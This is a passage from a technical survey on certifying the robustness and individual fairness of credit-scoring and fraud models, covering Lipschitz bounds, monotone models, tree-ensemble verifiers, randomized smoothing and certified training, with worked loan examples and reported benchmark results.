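In each of the two layers, the absolute weights going into a unit add up to 2, so multiplying these sums gives a constant of 4. The slope in a never exceeds 1 and the slope in b never exceeds 2, so adding these limits gives 3. But the slope in b is 2 only when h₂ is on, and within the box the slope in a is then 0. Bounding the slopes separately in each region therefore gives 2. The radius from this constant is exact, because y falls to 0 at (0.475, 0.425). Of the three constants, only 2 is small enough to certify the box with ε = 0.1.

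A single Lipschitz constant works for every applicant, so once it is known, each certificate takes only one evaluation of the model and a division. But finding the smallest valid constant for a large network means searching its linear regions, and there can be exponentially many. Multiplying bounds for the individual layers avoids this search but usually gives a constant too large to be useful.

### Monotone credit models

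Credit models are often easier to certify than image classifiers because lenders may want the score to move in only one direction with each input. Suppose the score never falls when income rises and never rises when the debt ratio rises, and each of these features can vary freely within its own range. The worst case for an approved applicant is then the lowest income combined with the highest debt ratio. Changing any other allowed pair of values to this one, one feature at a time, can never raise the score, so no allowed pair scores lower.

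The analyst must first establish that the model is monotone, either by building it that way or by a separate proof. For an approved applicant, it is then enough to evaluate the model once, at the least favourable corner of the box. If the model still approves there, the whole box has a certificate, and if not, the corner is a counterexample. For a refused applicant, the analyst checks the opposite corner. The check works whatever the model's internals, including for a network with a million parameters or an ensemble of a thousand trees.

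The two-input network is monotone over its box, since a − b is always positive there. The worst corner for the approved applicant is (0.5, 0.4), where y is 0.05. This one evaluation gives the exact minimum, which interval propagation did not find. Features without a natural order, such as the purpose of a loan, need a separate evaluation for each option, or ten evaluations for ten possible purposes.

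Linked features complicate this. Suppose the errors in a and b share a budget, so they can add up to at most 0.15 in total. A box wide enough to contain every such change lets each input move by 0.15, and its worst corner is (0.45, 0.45), where y is −0.05 and the lender refuses. But reaching that corner takes a total change of 0.30. Within the shared budget, the lowest score is 0.05, at (0.6, 0.45), so the approval is safe. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *CERBO*, prove that separate limits on the features cannot match a shared budget exactly. Such limits either include changes outside the budget or exclude some within it. A corner certificate for the larger box remains valid under the shared budget, but a failure there is inconclusive.

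A formula that links two inputs can mislead an analyst more seriously. Suppose a model penalises both a long loan term and a high monthly instalment:

score = 0.71 − instalment / 1,000 − months / 120.

The score is monotone in both inputs. The applicant, however, chooses only the term, and the instalment follows from it. For a loan of 12,000 dollars at 1 per cent a month:

| Term in months | Instalment in dollars | Score | Decision |
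|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 564.88 | −0.055 | Refuse |
| 36 | 398.57 | 0.011 | Approve |
| 48 | 316.01 | −0.006 | Refuse |
| 60 | 266.93 | −0.057 | Refuse |

The 36-month loan is approved, but an analyst who checks only the shortest and longest terms sees two refusals and might conclude that no term leads to approval. The model is monotone in each input separately, but its score is not monotone in the term the applicant chooses, because changing the term also changes the instalment. Treating the two inputs as independent would avoid the false certificate, because the corner with 24 months and an instalment of 266.93 dollars scores 0.243. However, no such loan exists, so the analyst would still have to search the feasible terms.

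### Bounds for tree ensembles

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019), an early result on boosted trees, applies the same feature-by-feature reasoning, first to stumps, which are trees that make a single comparison. Each stump depends on only one feature, so the total score splits into one sum per feature. The verifier sorts the thresholds, finds the lowest sum that each feature can reach within its range, and adds the results. This gives the exact minimum over a plain box in time proportional to T log T for T stumps, even if the model is not monotone. But sensitivity verification is hard even for stumps, because the solver also has to find the original applicant.

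For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein add up the worst leaf value that the altered row could reach in each tree. The bound is sound and fast but can combine leaves that no single row reaches. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees that decide by majority vote. A feature has the value 11 and can move by 2 either way. One tree changes its vote if the feature falls below 10, another if it rises above 12, and the third is unaffected. Checking the trees separately suggests that two of the three votes could change, which would reverse the decision. But the feature cannot be below 10 and above 12 at once, so at most one vote changes and the decision stays the same.

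Andriushchenko and Hein compared their bound with a mixed-integer solver. They did so for ordinary boosted trees and for trees that they had trained to lower the bound. Converted from error rates to accuracies, some of their results are:

| Data and radius | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, from the solver (%) | Certified accuracy, from the bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.3 | 19.0 | 18.2 |
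| | Robust | 99.3 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | Ordinary | 77.3 | 44.8 | 38.3 |
| | Robust | 72.7 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.6 | 10.4 | 0 |
| | Robust | 99.3 | 96.2 | 95.9 |

The bound certified none of the images on the ordinary digit model, although about a tenth were robust, but it was nearly exact on the robustly trained models. A lender who applies a fast bound to an existing model may therefore greatly underestimate its robustness, though none of the study's eleven datasets concerned credit.

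*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) later introduced Veritas, which returns bounds when an exact answer takes too long. BoxQTE, by Zhao and colleagues, estimates how much of the input space violates a fairness or robustness property. Its upper and lower bounds are valid whenever the user stops it.

Calzavara and colleagues instead restrict the model to make exact verification easy. If each feature can move by at most k, they require thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than 2k apart. No feature can then cross thresholds in two trees, so attacks on separate trees never conflict. For a plain box, the verifier only has to count the trees whose votes can change, and the decision is safe if they are fewer than half. Verification took seconds for ensembles of up to 101 trees. Accuracy was usually at most 0.03 lower than that of an ordinary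 forest.

This method may suit loan data less well. Calzavara and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with many features, at least 254 in each, and allowed changes of at most 0.015. A lender may have fewer than 50 features and want every tree to use income. With k = 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, thresholds must be more than 0.1 apart, so at most ten trees can split on income. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) applies the same approach to boosted models, which add up scores instead of counting votes.

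The most recent certifier with results on credit data, by Hossain and colleagues, has a different purpose, which is to certify that a refused applicant could gain approval through some manageable change. It goes through the trees in order, chooses a reachable branch in each, and keeps the box of inputs that all the choices allow. If the guaranteed score in the final box is above the cut-off, moving to the nearest point in that box leads to approval. The method takes milliseconds per person on standard boosted trees and needs no solver. It is sound but incomplete, and an ordinary search finds far more of the available changes.

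Hossain and colleagues ask whether any change would get an applicant approved, so finding one such change proves that the answer is yes. A lender may reasonably want to show that an applicant could win approval by paying off debt, and also want a robustness certificate proving that the same applicant could not win it by misstating income.

### Verified individual fairness

Researchers have applied the same methods to individual fairness, the requirement that a model treat similar people alike. An analyst changes a sensitive feature such as gender, allows small differences in the numerical features, and checks whether the decision can change.

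Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *FairNNV*, used an exact method. It passes the whole set of altered inputs through the network and splits the set wherever a ReLU unit can switch. The researchers verified networks on 100 randomly chosen people from each of three datasets. In the simplest check they changed only the sensitive feature, which was gender for the German credit data and age for a bank's marketing data:

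| Data | Neurons | Accuracy (%) | Verified share (%) | Seconds for 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 52 | 76.0 | 74 | 0.68 |
| | 102 | 74.7 | 77 | 0.84 |
| | 11 | 74.0 | 74 | 0.56 |
| Bank Marketing | 34 | 89.0 | 89 | 0.63 |
| | 20 | 88.8 | 85 | 0.63 |
| | 130 | 88.7 | 84 | 0.69 |

These times are weak evidence of how long a proof takes, because changing gender alone produces only one altered row per applicant, which can simply be run through the model. Taken at face value, the verified shares mean that changing gender would alter the credit decision for about a quarter of the applicants. That is a lot, and the verified shares are suspiciously close to the networks' accuracy. They would also be close if the tool compared each altered row with the recorded outcome instead of the network's original decision. The paper's definition uses the original decision, so the match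 may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to check the code before treating the figures as a measure of discrimination.

The harder check also let the numerical features vary by 0.02 to 0.1. Verification then took from a few seconds to several minutes, and the tool marked any cases remaining at the 600-second limit as unknown. The share of cases verified fell as the allowed differences grew, though less on German Credit than on census data. The largest network in the study had only 202 neurons, and Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge that their exact method is difficult to apply to larger ones.

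Tumlin and colleagues also examined three census models before and after a training method meant to remove bias. After the training, every fairness measure improved on ordinary test data, but the verified share was generally lower. They suggest that the training corrected the models' behaviour on the observed people but not in the surrounding regions, which the proofs also cover.

Khedr and Shoukry aim to prove fairness for every possible pair of similar applicants, including those unlike anyone in the data. They place two copies of the network side by side, feed one applicant to each, and add an output that is positive when the decisions differ. An ordinary verifier can search for a pair that makes this output positive. On the census data, networks that were fair around everyone in the dataset often failed this wider check. With one set of allowed differences, the network scored 100 per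 cent on the local check around known people and 57 per cent on the global check.

For German Credit they used networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons. The certified share is the percentage of combinations of categorical features for which the verifier found no unfair pair. The reported percentages fit a total of 81 combinations:

| Applicants may differ in | Training | Accuracy (%) | Certified share (%) | Combinations out of 81 |
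|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensitive feature only | Ordinary | 75.30 | 14.81 | 12 |
| | With a fairness bound | 72.66 | 92.59 | 75 |
| Numerical features as well | Ordinary | 75.30 | 8.64 | 7 |
| | With a fairness bound | 73.00 | 95.06 | 77 |

In the slowest case that Khedr and Shoukry report, training took less than 20 minutes, compared with 9 hours for an earlier method on a single layer of 100 neurons. The improvement in the certified share is large, but the share, like XCount's estimate, isn't weighted by how many applicants each combination describes. A model also can't lose much accuracy before it does no better than approving everybody. In the German data, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so approving everybody is about 70 per cent accurate and perfectly fair by this definition.

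The results that allow numerical differences have another limitation. Suppose any two applicants whose loan amounts differ by at most 0.05 must get the same decision. Then an applicant at 0.10 must be treated like one at 0.15, who must be treated like one at 0.20, and so on across the whole range. Zhao and colleagues also note that, without some exemption, the requirement rules out any decision boundary that depends on a continuous feature. In the 77 certified combinations, the network's decision therefore cannot depend on the numerical features that the check allowed to vary. A lender is unlikely to want a credit model that ignores the size of the loan. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by checking only predictions above a chosen confidence, so the model may still change its decision among borderline applicants.

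## Certificates from averaging over random noise

Exact solvers and bounds work from a model's internal structure, so they slow down or lose precision as the model grows. Randomized smoothing uses only the model's decisions, so it works for a model of any size or type, but the lender has to replace the model with a new one that decides by majority vote.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

To decide on an application x, the smoothed model makes many copies of it and adds random noise to each feature, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It runs the original model F, called the base model, on every copy and returns the most common decision:

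G(x) = the decision that F(x + noise) gives most often.

Let p be the probability that the base model gives this decision on a noisy copy. For two classes, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that G keeps its decision for every alteration whose Euclidean length is below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32. If p is 0.5 or less, there is no certificate.

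The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. Altering an application by a distance r moves its cloud by r, but many points remain likely under both clouds, so the vote cannot change abruptly. The vote falls fastest if the base model has a straight decision boundary at right angles to the move. Even then, the probability of the original decision is still

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

For r = 0.20 in the example, this is Φ(1.28 − 0.80), or about 0.68, so the decision does not change. The probability falls to one half when r equals R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that knowing p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius.

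The three-feature scorecard has such a straight boundary. With σ = 0.25, the refused applicant's noisy copies have scores with a mean of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.573, so the scorecard refuses 60.3 per cent of them. The formula gives a radius of 0.065, which is the exact Euclidean distance to the boundary. But smoothing never changes a linear model's decisions, so a lender with a scorecard gains nothing from it.

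### Why the probability must be a lower bound

For most models nobody can calculate p, so the analyst estimates it from a sample of copies. If 90 per cent of them vote to refuse, the true probability could be 0.85, and a radius based on 0.90 would then be too large. The analyst therefore uses a lower confidence bound, a value that p falls below only if the sample was unusually favourable. The analyst identifies the majority decision beforehand from a small separate sample, so that the same votes are not used both to choose the decision and to measure its support.

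With σ = 0.25, 99.9 per cent confidence and 90 per cent of the copies in agreement, the results are:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.32 |

The sample size also limits the largest radius the method can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius at σ = 0.25 is only 0.95. More noise raises that limit but hides more of the information the model needs to decide correctly.

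The confidence level applies to each certificate separately. A lender that issues 10,000 certificates at 99.9 per cent confidence should expect up to ten of them to be wrong. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also cause errors. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which the standard procedure produces wrong certificates, and proposes a corrected procedure.

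### The certificate belongs to the smoothed model

*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, points out that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. The base model may behave differently. Suppose a base model refuses everyone with an income below 0.5, except that a glitch makes it approve incomes between 0.41 and 0.42. With σ = 0.05, it refuses 90.1 per cent of the noisy copies of an applicant at 0.40. The certified radius is 0.064, so the smoothed model refuses every income from 0.336 to 0.464, but the base model still approves an applicant at 0.415. A lender that computes certificates by smoothing but continues to use the base model has no guarantee.

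The lender therefore needs a vote for every live decision, although a vote takes far fewer copies than a certificate. If the vote is too close, the procedure abstains. On a large image dataset, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 copies, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. In lending, someone would have to handle these cases by hand, and an adversary can deliberately cause abstentions by creating close votes.

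Certification with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds per image, and a prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of smoothing. Credit models are usually much smaller than image networks, so the delay matters little to a lender with a day to decide. It matters more for a fraud model that has to answer while a customer waits at the till.

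### Units, categories and rules

A Euclidean radius combines changes in different units into one number. An analyst might divide each feature by its standard deviation, for example 40,000 euros for income and 5 for the number of open accounts. A radius of 0.32 then covers a misstatement of 12,800 euros in income, or of one account together with about 10,000 euros in income. The scaling determines how many euros count as much as one account, and that ratio may be unrelated to how easily an applicant can misstate either feature.

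The analyst can choose a separate noise level σᵢ for each feature. The certificate then covers every set of changes δᵢ for which

(δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δₙ/σₙ)² < (Φ⁻¹(p))².

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric certificates of this kind, which cover regions that are wider in some directions than in others.

A ball of a given radius also covers a smaller box when there are more features. A ball of radius R contains the box in which each of n features moves by up to R/√n. For R = 0.32, each feature can move by up to 0.047 with 47 features and 0.13 with six. Adding noise only to the features an applicant can alter therefore makes the guarantee more useful, provided the other features really are fixed.

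Categorical features are a bigger problem. Noise turns the code (1, 0, 0) for a loan's purpose into something like (0.9, 0.3, −0.2), which matches no purpose. Switching from one purpose to another moves the code by √2, or about 1.41, far beyond a radius of 0.32. At σ = 0.25, the method could not certify the prediction against that switch even if the model classified 100,000 noisy copies the same way.

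Noise also breaks the rules that link features. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding the noisy copies that break a rule and counting votes among the rest can produce false certificates. In the paper's example, a model with one input gives one answer below −1 and the other above 1, and a filter discards everything in between. With σ = 1 and an input of −0.1, 57.6 per cent of the remaining copies give the first answer. The usual formula then gives a radius of 0.19, but the smoothed decision changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The formula fails because the share of discarded copies changes as the input moves. If the analyst instead calculates each answer's share of all the copies, including the discarded ones, the version of the formula that uses both shares gives the correct radius of 0.1.

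Discarding noisy copies is safe if the permitted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The rule that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts gives a convex region if both are treated as continuous. The loan instalment formula and whole-number counts do not, so the analyst can instead repair each noisy copy by rounding the counts and recalculating the instalment. Khilji and colleagues confirm that a fixed repair after the noise preserves the usual certificate, because the repair effectively becomes part of the base model.

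### Exact smoothing of decision stumps

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate p without sampling for one type of model, ensembles of decision stumps. Each stump uses only one feature, and the noise in each feature is independent of the noise in the others. The method can therefore group the stumps by feature, calculate the probability of each possible subtotal, and combine the features one at a time.

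In an invented example, a lender uses an ensemble of four stumps. An applicant gets one point each for an income above 0.3, an income above 0.6, a debt ratio of at most 0.5, and a low-risk loan purpose. The lender approves applicants with at least three points. An applicant with an income of 0.9, a debt ratio of 0.2 and a low-risk purpose gets all four points.

With σ = 0.25, noise leaves the income above 0.6 with probability 0.885, between 0.3 and 0.6 with probability 0.107, and below 0.3 with probability 0.008. It leaves the debt ratio at 0.5 or less with probability 0.885. Multiplying and adding these probabilities gives the distribution of points from the two numerical features:

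| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.196 | 0.783 |

The purpose receives no noise and always adds its point, so the applicant needs two more points. The probability of approval is 0.196 + 0.783 = 0.98, and the certified radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.98) = 0.51.

In a real ensemble, the number of possible totals could grow exponentially with the number of features. Horváth and colleagues prevent this by rounding each stump's output to one of about 100 levels when they build the model, so that many combinations share the same total. The certificates hold with certainty, apart from computer rounding error, and the model never abstains. On a task with handwritten digits, certification took less than a millisecond per image. The average certified radius was 33 per cent larger than with 100,000 random copies, because sampling did not limit it.

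The method does not extend to arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees, whose outputs can depend on the same feature in combination with different sets of other features. A lender with an ordinary boosted model would have to train a new model to use it.

### Joint certificates for numbers and categories

Horváth and colleagues also cover an adversary who can change a limited number of categorical features. For each of these features, they find the category that would most weaken the current decision. If the adversary may change k features, they add up the k largest effects and subtract the sum from the ensemble's total before calculating p.

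In the invented ensemble, the worst change of purpose removes one point. The applicant then needs all three points from the numerical features, which happens with probability 0.783, and the radius falls from 0.51 to 0.20. The joint certificate covers a change of purpose together with any numerical change shorter than 0.20.

Two separate certificates would not give this guarantee. The smoothed model still approves the applicant if only the purpose changes, or if only the numbers change, to an income of 0.55 and a debt ratio of 0.55 (a move of 0.495). If both change, the probability of approval drops to 0.18 and the model refuses.

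The researchers tested joint certificates on two public datasets. CREDIT has 13 categorical and 7 numerical features, which match the German credit data, and the task is to predict whether a customer is a high or low default risk. ADULT contains American census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. The measure is balanced certified accuracy, the average of the certified accuracies for the two classes. The radius is in standard deviations of the numerical features. These are averages over five divisions of the data, in per cent:

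| Data | Features used | Categories changed | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREDIT | Numerical | – | 59.4 | 51.3 | 39.6 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| | Categorical | 0 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| | Both | 0 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 53.3 | 49.2 |
| | Both | 1 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 42.1 | 35.4 | 31.1 |
| | Both | 2 | 29.8 | 27.9 | 24.5 | 18.7 | 15.5 |
| ADULT | Numerical | – | 74.3 | 65.5 | 42.3 | 13.7 | 4.4 |
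| | Categorical | 0 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| | Both | 0 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 68.0 | 48.4 | 34.2 |
| | Both | 1 | 66.2 | 61.5 | 52.8 | 33.1 | 20.5 |
| | Both | 2 | 50.7 | 45.4 | 36.2 | 19.7 | 11.7 |

Adding categorical features to a numerical model improved both clean and certified balanced accuracy. On CREDIT, the average across data splits rose from 59.4 to 65.3 per cent on clean data and from 39.6 to 62.1 per cent at a radius of 0.50. The paper's main results, which come from a single split, show a much larger improvement on clean data, from 56.1 to 74.1 per cent. The averages are more reliable, though the CREDIT results still vary by about four percentage points between splits.

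The gain on clean data disappears when every applicant counts equally. Ordinary accuracy then falls from 63.7 to 59.3 per cent on CREDIT and from 74.2 to 70.0 per cent on ADULT. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.50 still rises, from 43.5 to 55.8 per cent on CREDIT and from 37.5 to 58.6 per cent on ADULT.

The categorical features help largely because changes to the numbers do not affect them. A model that uses only categories therefore has the same certified accuracy at every radius. If the adversary can change only numbers, that model does better than the combined one at radii of 0.25 and above on both datasets. The numerical features become useful for robustness when the adversary may also change a category. On CREDIT, with one category changed and the numbers fixed, certified accuracy is 44.7 per cent for the categorical model and 48.2 per cent for the combined model.

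A rule that gives everyone the same answer has a balanced certified accuracy of 50 per cent under any change. On CREDIT, the combined model falls below this level when even one category can change, so the joint certificates guarantee little on these data. On ADULT, the combined model stays above 50 per cent up to a radius of 0.50 when one category can change.

### Smoothing for tabular data in 2025 and 2026

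Almost no research appears to have applied smoothing to credit or fraud models still. The closest recent work, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026), presents a method for inputs that mix numbers and categories. The method adds normally distributed noise to the numbers, randomly replaces some of the categories, and calculates the worst case for both kinds of change together. Unlike the stump method, it works with any base model, but it relies on sampling.

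Delattre and colleagues developed this method mainly for safety filters that read text and images. They describe their one tabular experiment, which used a linear model on ADULT, as a sanity check. With no changed categories, they certified correct predictions for over 30 per cent of people up to a radius of 1.9. With two changed categories, they certified none beyond 0.75. About three quarters of the people in ADULT earn 50,000 dollars or less, so a model that always predicted this would be about 75 per cent accurate at any radius.

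Network security has a threat model closer to that of fraud detection, because the attacker controls only some features of the traffic. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, adds noise only to those features. On one dataset, abstentions fell from 68 per cent with noise on every feature to 8 per cent with this method. The language models in the study also had to be trained on noisy data. Certified accuracy on two datasets was 68 to 100 per cent with this training, compared with 14 to 57 per cent without it.

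Li's treatment of categories would not suit a lender. The study places 66 network services in an arbitrary order on a line from 0 to 1, about 0.015 apart. A radius of 0.05 therefore covers a switch to any of the three nearest codes on either side, but not to the others. The two values of a yes-or-no flag are 1 apart, so Li's radii of 0.05 to 0.15 exclude any change to a flag, even though the attacker controls it. In a fraud model, such a certificate would not cover a simple switch of device.

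A lender that sets interest rates from a predicted probability needs a guarantee about that probability as well as the decision. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certifies confidence scores and mentions credit scoring as a possible use, but does not guarantee that the scores match actual frequencies. Zhang and Frank (2026) say in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* that smoothing for numerical outputs remains under-explored. They use the slope of the smoothed model to obtain tighter certificates, and demonstrate the method by estimating the rotation of handwritten digits.

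## Hybrid methods: combining training with proof

A proof method often fails on a model that its developers trained only for accuracy. Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees became far easier to certify when training also lowered the provable bound. Combining training with proof in this way is one meaning of "hybrid". Researchers also use the word for other combinations, which do not produce certificates:

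| Method | What it combines | Does it give a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Certified training | Training and a provable bound on the loss | Yes, once a verifier has checked the finished model |
| Gradient penalty | Training and sensitivity analysis | No |
| Robust embeddings | A network's category codes and ordinary decision trees | Not by itself |
| Explanation-guided defence | Feature attributions and attack detection or training | No |

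Training on several attacks at once, as Niewzwaag and colleagues did, also doesn't certify robustness. Combined methods specific to hedging models aim for robustness over an ambiguity set of price distributions.

### Certified training step by step

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst row that a search has found. Certified training lowers a number that the worst-case loss cannot exceed. For each loan in a batch, the training software replaces the row with a range for every feature and passes the ranges through the network by interval propagation. This gives a lower bound on the score of the correct decision. The software computes the loss at that bound and changes the parameters to reduce it. Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, a doctoral thesis, gives the order of the three losses:

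loss on the row a search found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss at the provable bound.

The two-input credit network from the section on bounds shows one step. Its score is

y = v₁h₁ − v₂h₂ + c, with h₁ = max(0, a − b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1).

At the start v₁ and v₂ are 1 and c is −0.05. Suppose the approved applicant at a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 did repay, and each input may be wrong by up to 0.1:

| | Score y | Loss |
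|---|---|---|
| Unaltered row | 0.25 | 0.576 |
| True worst case, at (0.5, 0.4) | 0.05 | 0.668 |
| Interval bound | −0.05 | 0.718 |

The interval bound equals 0.1v₁ − 0.1v₂ + c. If only these three parameters change, one step of size 0.1 moves v₁ to 1.005, v₂ to 0.995 and c to 0.001. The bound rises to 0.002, so interval propagation can now certify an approval that it could not before.

The step also has a drawback, because raising c by about 0.05 lifts nearly every score. An applicant at (0.50, 0.48), whom the lender would have refused with a score of −0.03, now gets the loan with a score of 0.02. In a real batch, borrowers who defaulted would push c back down.

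Certified training is also harder to run than this example suggests. Durand notes that it needs specially chosen starting weights and a long schedule that begins with ordinary training and then gradually increases ε to its final value.

### Why interval training over-regularises

Regularisation is any pressure during training towards a simpler or less sensitive model, and too much of it removes useful distinctions. The training step above lowered v₂ because the interval bound combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, a combination that no applicant can have. At the true worst case, h₂ is 0 and v₂ has no effect, so adversarial training there would not have changed v₂. Repeated over many steps and layers, this unnecessary pressure weakens connections that the network needs to tell good borrowers from bad ones.

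Verifiers that compute tighter bounds can make the training problem too complicated to solve well, as Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that training with tighter linear relaxations has consistently given worse results than training with crude intervals. One proposed explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss jump as the weights change, which sends gradient descent in the wrong direction.

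### Mixing in an adversarial loss

The successful remedy has been to keep the intervals but give them less weight. A method called MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss,

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is adversarial training, which tends to give good accuracy under attack but a network that verifiers can rarely certify. At α = 1 it is pure interval training, which gives a network that is easy to certify but less accurate. In the example, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693.

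Between the extremes, the mixed loss can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the model is robust. A verifier has to certify the model after training. Developers can accept this because verifiers that split ReLU units into cases are much more precise than the interval bounds used in training.

The interval loss can be vastly larger than the adversarial loss, so the value of α is not a simple measure of how much certification matters. In one experiment with an 18-layer image network, Durand set α to 10⁻¹⁵. Melis and colleagues tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05 on another network. As they reduced α, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

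SABR, another mixed method, runs interval propagation on a small box around an altered row instead of on the whole perturbation set. In the example, the search found its worst row in a corner of the original box. A box half as wide in each direction, placed in that corner, has a from 0.5 to 0.6 and b from 0.3 to 0.4. In this smaller box, h₂ is always 0 and the interval bound is 0.05, the true minimum, so training no longer pushes v₂ down. But the bound covers only a quarter of the original box, so SABR too needs a verifier after training.

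### Clean and certified accuracy in 2026

AD-CERT, a method from Melis and colleagues, replaces the adversarial loss with a comparison between two networks. They first train a "teacher" network adversarially. They then train a "student" network of the same design to match, on altered images, the teacher's predictions on the unaltered ones. An interval loss during this second stage makes the student easier to certify.

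The results below come from image benchmarks. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in 10 classes and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A radius of 2/255 lets every colour value move by about 0.008 on a 0-to-1 scale, and 8/255 by about 0.031. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
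| Intervals only | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

CC-DIST also uses a teacher, but matches the networks' internal features instead of their predictions. SortNet is a network architecture whose output can never change more than its input, so it has a built-in Lipschitz bound.

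At the smallest CIFAR-10 radius, MTL-IBP improves on pure interval training by 11 percentage points in clean accuracy and 8 in certified accuracy. At 8/255, it adds about 6 points of clean accuracy but almost no certified accuracy. Even the best methods still lose substantial clean accuracy. At 8/255, the AD-CERT student is almost 20 points less accurate on clean images than its teacher.

Differences of a few tenths of a point between methods mean little. AD-CERT's certified accuracy exceeds the best earlier result for ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 points across these three tests. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports larger gains from tuning the settings of existing methods more thoroughly. SABR gained over a point in both clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and MTL-IBP gained about two points on TinyImageNet.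 At 8/255, the paper found only marginal progress since the first interval methods.

Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of choosing settings on the same images used for the final score. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results were always worse, and they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. A lender that tries certified training should reserve a set of loans for the final test.

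These results do not show how much accuracy a lender would lose through certified training. A credit network is usually smaller than an image network, which helps keep the bounds tight, but its perturbation set may be much wider than 8/255. The closest evidence from credit comes from Khedr and Shoukry, who trained with a fairness bound on the German data. This greatly raised the certified share but lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

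### Certified training without certificates

Durand also uses provable bounds to improve adversarial training. Searching for attacks with a single gradient step takes little computation, but can lead to "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network still resists single-step attacks while its accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero. Adding a carefully tuned interval loss can prevent this on several datasets and network designs. In other settings, it narrows the gap between single-step training and multi-step training, which takes more computation. The method aims to improve accuracy under attack, so the network may still be impossible to certify.

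### Robustness over chosen features

The thesis also introduces Feature Subset Certified Training, which Durand developed to explain decisions. It enforces robustness only over selected features of each input. In these explanations, a feature is irrelevant if changing it provably cannot alter the decision. A network robust to changes in every feature at once would make them all irrelevant, leaving nothing to explain. Training over only some features avoids this. On TinyImageNet with a large perturbation budget, the method gave the best balance between accuracy, the ability to explain decisions and the length of the explanations.

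A lender could instead select the fields that applicants control. During interval propagation, those fields would have a range and the verified fields would keep a single value. If the lender has verified b in the two-input network, the applicant at (0.6, 0.3) can vary only a, from 0.5 to 0.7. The interval bound rises from −0.05 to 0.15, and the loss at the bound falls from 0.718 to 0.621. The original network is already certified for this smaller set, so there is less need for training to weaken its connections.

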